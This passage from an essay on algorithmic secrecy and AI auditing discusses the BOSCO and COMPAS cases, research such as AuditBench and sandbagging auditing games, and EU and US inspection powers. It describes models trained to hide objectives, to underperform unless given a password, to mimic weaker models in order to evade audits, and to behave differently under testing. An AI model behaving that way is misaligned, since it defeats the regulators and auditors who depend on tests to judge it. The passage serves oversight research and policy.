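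On security, the government cited a report by the National Cryptologic Centre, which found that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe. The Tribunal Supremo replied that a risk common to all software could not by itself justify a refusal, because then nobody could obtain source code under the transparency law. It also noted that outside scrutiny can expose flaws early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact tracing app.

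The court held that a description of what BOSCO does was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program followed the legal conditions for the discount. Of these cases, the ruling gives the strongest support for looking inside a system that a government uses. But it would be harder to apply to the outsourced systems that worried Schaake. If a contractor had written BOSCO and hoped to sell it elsewhere, the argument about investment would have been stronger, and the state would have had to consider the contractor's commercial interests as well as its own.

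### A risk score in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and it rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how the program weighs different factors.

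In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis sought a new sentencing hearing rather than disclosure of the COMPAS code. He argued that the code's secrecy violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the argument because he could see his scores, check the 21 questions and answers in the report, and offer other evidence that the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

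The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) gives the vote as 7-0 and notes that the developer had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The court allowed judges to consider the scores as long as they were not the deciding factor. It also required presentence reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including the developer's refusal to disclose how COMPAS calculates risk.

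Loomis could check the answers, including that the police had arrested him twelve times, but he could not find out how much those arrests had raised his score. The judges did not know either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the program's history and accuracy. The Wisconsin court ruled without seeing the trade secret, whereas nine years later the Court of Justice in Luxembourg required the company in the case before it to give its secret to whoever was judging the claim.

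Secrecy was only part of the reason Wisconsin knew so little about COMPAS. The state had adopted the program for its corrections officers in 2012 but had not completed a study of how well it worked on Wisconsin's own population. New York had done so and judged the program's accuracy satisfactory. Such a study compares scores with later offences and does not need the formula. ProPublica, an American news organisation, also worked without the formula when it analysed about 10,000 defendants in Florida. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, which Northpointe disputed.

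### Who is kept out

CK and Loomis both wanted to challenge a result produced by software, and secrecy was the most direct obstacle because they could not learn how a company had reached that result. EU law now lets someone in CK's position have a judge or regulator examine the secrecy claim, while the Wisconsin decision gave defendants only a warning to the sentencing judge.

Journalists and researchers have fewer legal ways to get this information. They can request documents from public bodies, but freedom of information laws often exempt trade secrets and usually don't cover private companies. Buccafusco and colleagues point to a watchdog group that wanted to check the US Federal Aviation Administration's work and sued for documents the agency had used to recertify Boeing's 737 MAX. ProPublica's analysis shows that outsiders can sometimes manage without access to the trade secret, but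 only if they can get enough results to study.

The evidence that secrecy stops regulators is much weaker. No authority in the three cases demanded an algorithm and lost to a trade secret claim. In Spain the problem was that no independent body checked whether programs like BOSCO worked correctly, and clearer trade secret exemptions would not have created one. The data protection agency had ruled in 2024 that BOSCO makes automated decisions about individuals, but its job is to protect personal data, not to check that electricity discounts reach the right people.

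Court cases, however, are a poor measure of how often secrecy prevents scrutiny. Few people would spend years in court over a €10 phone contract, and few organisations would pursue a ministry for as long as Civio did. There is also no judgment when a regulator accepts a summary in place of the code, or never asks for the code because a company's lawyers have called it confidential. But companies that cooperate do not appear in the law reports either, so the published cases could also make secrecy look more obstructive than it usually is.

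### The value of secrecy

Buccafusco and colleagues illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of secrecy with a music streaming service that might spend millions of dollars on an algorithm to match songs to listeners' moods. Patent and copyright law would probably not protect the algorithm, so without trade secret law the service might not invest in it. But the algorithm could also be steering listeners away from independent artists or cutting musicians' royalties, and secrecy would hide that.

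They call this problem an information paradox, because a court often cannot tell whether a secret deserves protection until someone has examined it, but wide disclosure destroys the secret. The legal tests do not help, since they show only that a company values the information and has tried to keep it secret. Charging companies for secrecy would not help much either, because a company with something to hide would pay at least as readily as an honest one.

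Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, puts more emphasis on the harm. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that proprietary algorithms are hard to scrutinize and that courts too often deny defendants the source code behind the evidence against them. Because she expects little from legislators, she wants companies to adopt codes of conduct and impact statements, and she wants the law to protect whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could help a regulator that does not know what to ask for, but only if someone inside the company has noticed the problem and will risk reporting it.

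Defenders of secrecy also argue that people could game a system if they knew how it worked. A taxpayer who knew what level of deductions triggered an audit, for example, could stay just below it. This is a good reason not to publish a program that detects fraud, but not a reason to withhold it from an inspector who keeps the method confidential. The argument is also weaker for systems such as BOSCO, which applies conditions that anyone can read in Spanish law, and COMPAS, which relies largely on a criminal history that the defendant cannot change.

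The argument from investment also has little force against confidential inspection, which Buccafusco and colleagues accept is compatible with trade secret protection. They worry that judges and agencies often lack the resources to analyse what they receive, so they think wider disclosure may sometimes be necessary. They see no general solution and favour limits on secrecy designed for particular settings. The right to inspect algorithms that Schaake proposes would therefore achieve little unless the authority also had people who could understand them.

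## What auditors of AI models need to see

Schaake's phrase about looking "under the algorithmic hood" suits conventional software, where an expert can find a fault by reading the code, as academics did in the Volkswagen scandal. When an AI model behaves differently during a test, there may be no passage of code that causes the difference, because the model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, and a large model has billions of them.

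The models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) show how little the code may reveal. They are 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, with four versions per behaviour. Some flatter users, some subtly favour Russia in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The same program can run all 56 versions, so an inspector who read it would find no difference between them. The training code would show which of four combinations of methods produced a version, but the behaviour itself came from the training data.

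Source code can still help an inspector. The software around a model may filter its answers or reject some job applications before they reach the model, and the training code can show what the developer rewarded the model for. But an authority that could demand only source code would lack most of what it needs to examine a model.

### What each kind of access adds

Suppose a labour inspectorate suspects that a model for ranking job applicants discriminates against older people. With black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, it could test thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. If older applicants consistently scored lower, the inspectorate would have good evidence of discrimination without knowing how the model worked.

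*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access to an AI system for an informative audit. It points out that they can easily query a system many times, whatever its inner workings, and that black-box access carries fewer risks than stronger forms. The paper goes too far in describing the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, because auditors can try only some of the possible inputs, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

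White-box access lets the inspectorate study the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an application and producing a score. The inspectorate could train a probe, a simple statistical tool that looks for patterns in the activations, to check whether they contain information about age even when applicants leave it out. A positive result would be a reason to investigate further, but it would not prove that the model uses this information in its ranking. White-box access may also let auditors train the model further to see whether it has abilities it does not normally show.

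The training data might explain the discrimination if, for instance, it includes years of decisions by managers who preferred younger applicants. Internal documents might show that the developer had found the problem in its own tests and released the model anyway, which auditors couldn't learn by querying the model.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made an early case for giving auditors more than query access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Researchers have since tested how much different kinds of access help by planting behaviours in models and asking auditors to find them.

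### Experiments with planted behaviours

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting the system that rewarded its answers and trained it to conceal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found the objective without knowing in advance what it was. This shows that auditors can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often they would, or to separate the effect of access from that of a team's skill. The same people also cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

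AuditBench avoids this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. They had trained the models not to admit their behaviours when asked.

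| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and honesty steering, a white-box tool | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer. A second AI model generated varied prompts for all three techniques. Without those prompts, they did no better than chat alone.

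These methods are black-box because the auditor sees only outputs, but they require more control over the input than a chat window offers. A regulator with an ordinary customer's account would therefore be unable to use the most effective methods in this experiment.

The white-box tools did less well, although they helped with some models. Honesty steering, which changes a model's activations to push it towards honest answers, often made models claim faults they did not have. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that people can interpret. With this tool, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 using chat alone and 15 using prefilling with generated prompts.

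These results are evidence that access to a model's internals doesn't always improve an audit, but they are weaker evidence that black-box access is enough. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to recognise a model without one. The black-box tools had most of their success on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on those models, perhaps because it led them to reproduce parts of the documents. An auditor with the training data could have read the documents directly. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

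Black-box methods did worse when auditors had to find out what a model could do rather than how it behaved. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute ran with others. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team, of three or four people, had to identify which models were sandbagging.

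The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models. Their opponents had made the black-box methods fail by training the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. Probes worked better, but they gave false alarms when models had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

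The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, and the auditors caught the sandbagger they had missed earlier. But the same training also improved some of the benign models, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance.

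The contest involved one team of auditors and ten models, counting those in a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often such audits would fail. The sandbaggers were also artificial, and Taylor and colleagues note that models that underperform for other reasons might be easier or harder to catch. Still, the contest is a reasonable imitation of a dishonest developer trying to fool a regulator. The auditors had prepared their methods beforehand and could study the models' internals, so a legal right to look inside would not have helped an inexperienced authority much by itself.

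The two experiments are compatible. Varied prompts can draw out a behaviour that a model shows in the right circumstances, but a model that is sandbagging can look like one that lacks the ability. A regulator who wanted to know whether a model could help with cyberattacks would therefore need permission to train it as well as to query it. Records of its training would also help, because sandbagging can be accidental. For example, a developer might try to remove a dangerous ability but only suppress it, and an auditor could learn from the records where to look.

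*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) gives another reason to look at activations. Capable models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The paper proposes training probes to predict from a model's activations whether it is being tested. If a probe does better than chance, the model has information it could use to behave differently during tests. This doesn't show that the model uses it, but it helps auditors judge how far to trust a good test result.

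### What the EU may inspect

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission much of the access that these experiments suggest it needs. Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission request the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must prepare, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

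The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another. It usually provides black-box access, although a developer can build one that offers more.

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, which is odd because the code reveals little about a model. However, "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include weights, and the Commission evidently wanted them. CMS, another law firm, reports that the Commission's draft of the detailed rules listed model weights and the infrastructure hosting a model. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* adds that the draft required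 developers to give timely and effective access, while allowing safeguards for confidentiality.

The final regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists technical access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information among its subjects. This arrangement resembles the confidential inspection Schaake proposed in her Brookings article. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, not from the code of practice she later helped to draft.

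Article 92 covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot use it to examine some of the systems that worry Schaake, such as a specialised model that only ranks job applicants. The Act regulates such software separately, as a high-risk system.

The Commission's powers also take effect in stages. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover. As of December 2026, enforcement is only four months old, so it is too early to tell how much access the Commission will demand or how hard companies will resist.

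### What the United States may inspect

American officials have also gained access to powerful models, but on a much weaker legal basis. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the order promises participating companies confidentiality and intellectual property protection but does not settle the details.

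The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Europe because, if the framework does restrict sharing, an American company could be unable to meet an Article 92 request without breaking its arrangement with Washington.

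The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers the framework a form of licensing in practice. In June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access, so other companies had good reason to cooperate. Officials may therefore see a great deal, but government secrecy prevents the public from judging whether officials look at the right things or treat companies equally.

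There are also doubts about the testers' independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes how the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, to report to it informally. Schaake's "proper authorities" would need to be independent too, because an evaluator under political pressure might treat a favoured company leniently or a disfavoured one harshly.

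Outside auditors may provide a check on both companies and officials. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. Hiring an auditor could mean anything from giving a consultant a chat account to giving a team months of access to the model's weights.

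Congress is considering more formal arrangements. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals, none of which is law. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. MONITOR would require approval before release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and companies could release several generations of models in that time.

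### Theft and leaks

Weights need more protection than most trade secrets. Someone who stole a copy could run the model without paying to train it, and could train it further to remove its safeguards. No court could reliably recover every copy. Even if a developer spends heavily on security, an auditor may store the weights on a less secure computer. Auditors also learn about a company's methods, and some of them may later work for its competitors.

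These are good reasons not to give every auditor a copy of the weights, but the techniques in the experiments don't require one. Auditors can send prompts, record activations and train a model on a few examples while the weights stay on the developer's computers. They could work on the developer's premises or through a controlled interface that returns only results. The developer could limit how much data leaves the system and keep a log to trace any leak. Duties of confidence and restrictions on working for competitors would help protect methods that auditors remember.

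The drawback is that the developer then controls what the auditors see. It could show them a different model from the one it sells, or watch their tests and prepare for the next ones. To detect a swapped model, auditors could take a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and check it against the model in public use. They would also need a private workspace where the developer could not read their prompts. These measures would take some control away from the developer without requiring it to hand over the weights.

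The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside companies, which could keep weights in one place and let evaluators repeat their checks as a model changed. But evaluators who work beside developers for years may come to depend on their cooperation. Independent organisations would have more distance from developers, but using them would mean securing more people and computers.

The risk also depends on what the auditor is investigating. To investigate age discrimination, a labour inspectorate could begin with paired applications and the developer's own test results, and ask for white-box access only if these left the matter unresolved. That order would be a mistake for an authority checking whether a model has dangerous abilities, because a model that deliberately underperforms can pass the black-box tests. From the start, the authority should have permission to train the model on the developer's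 computers.
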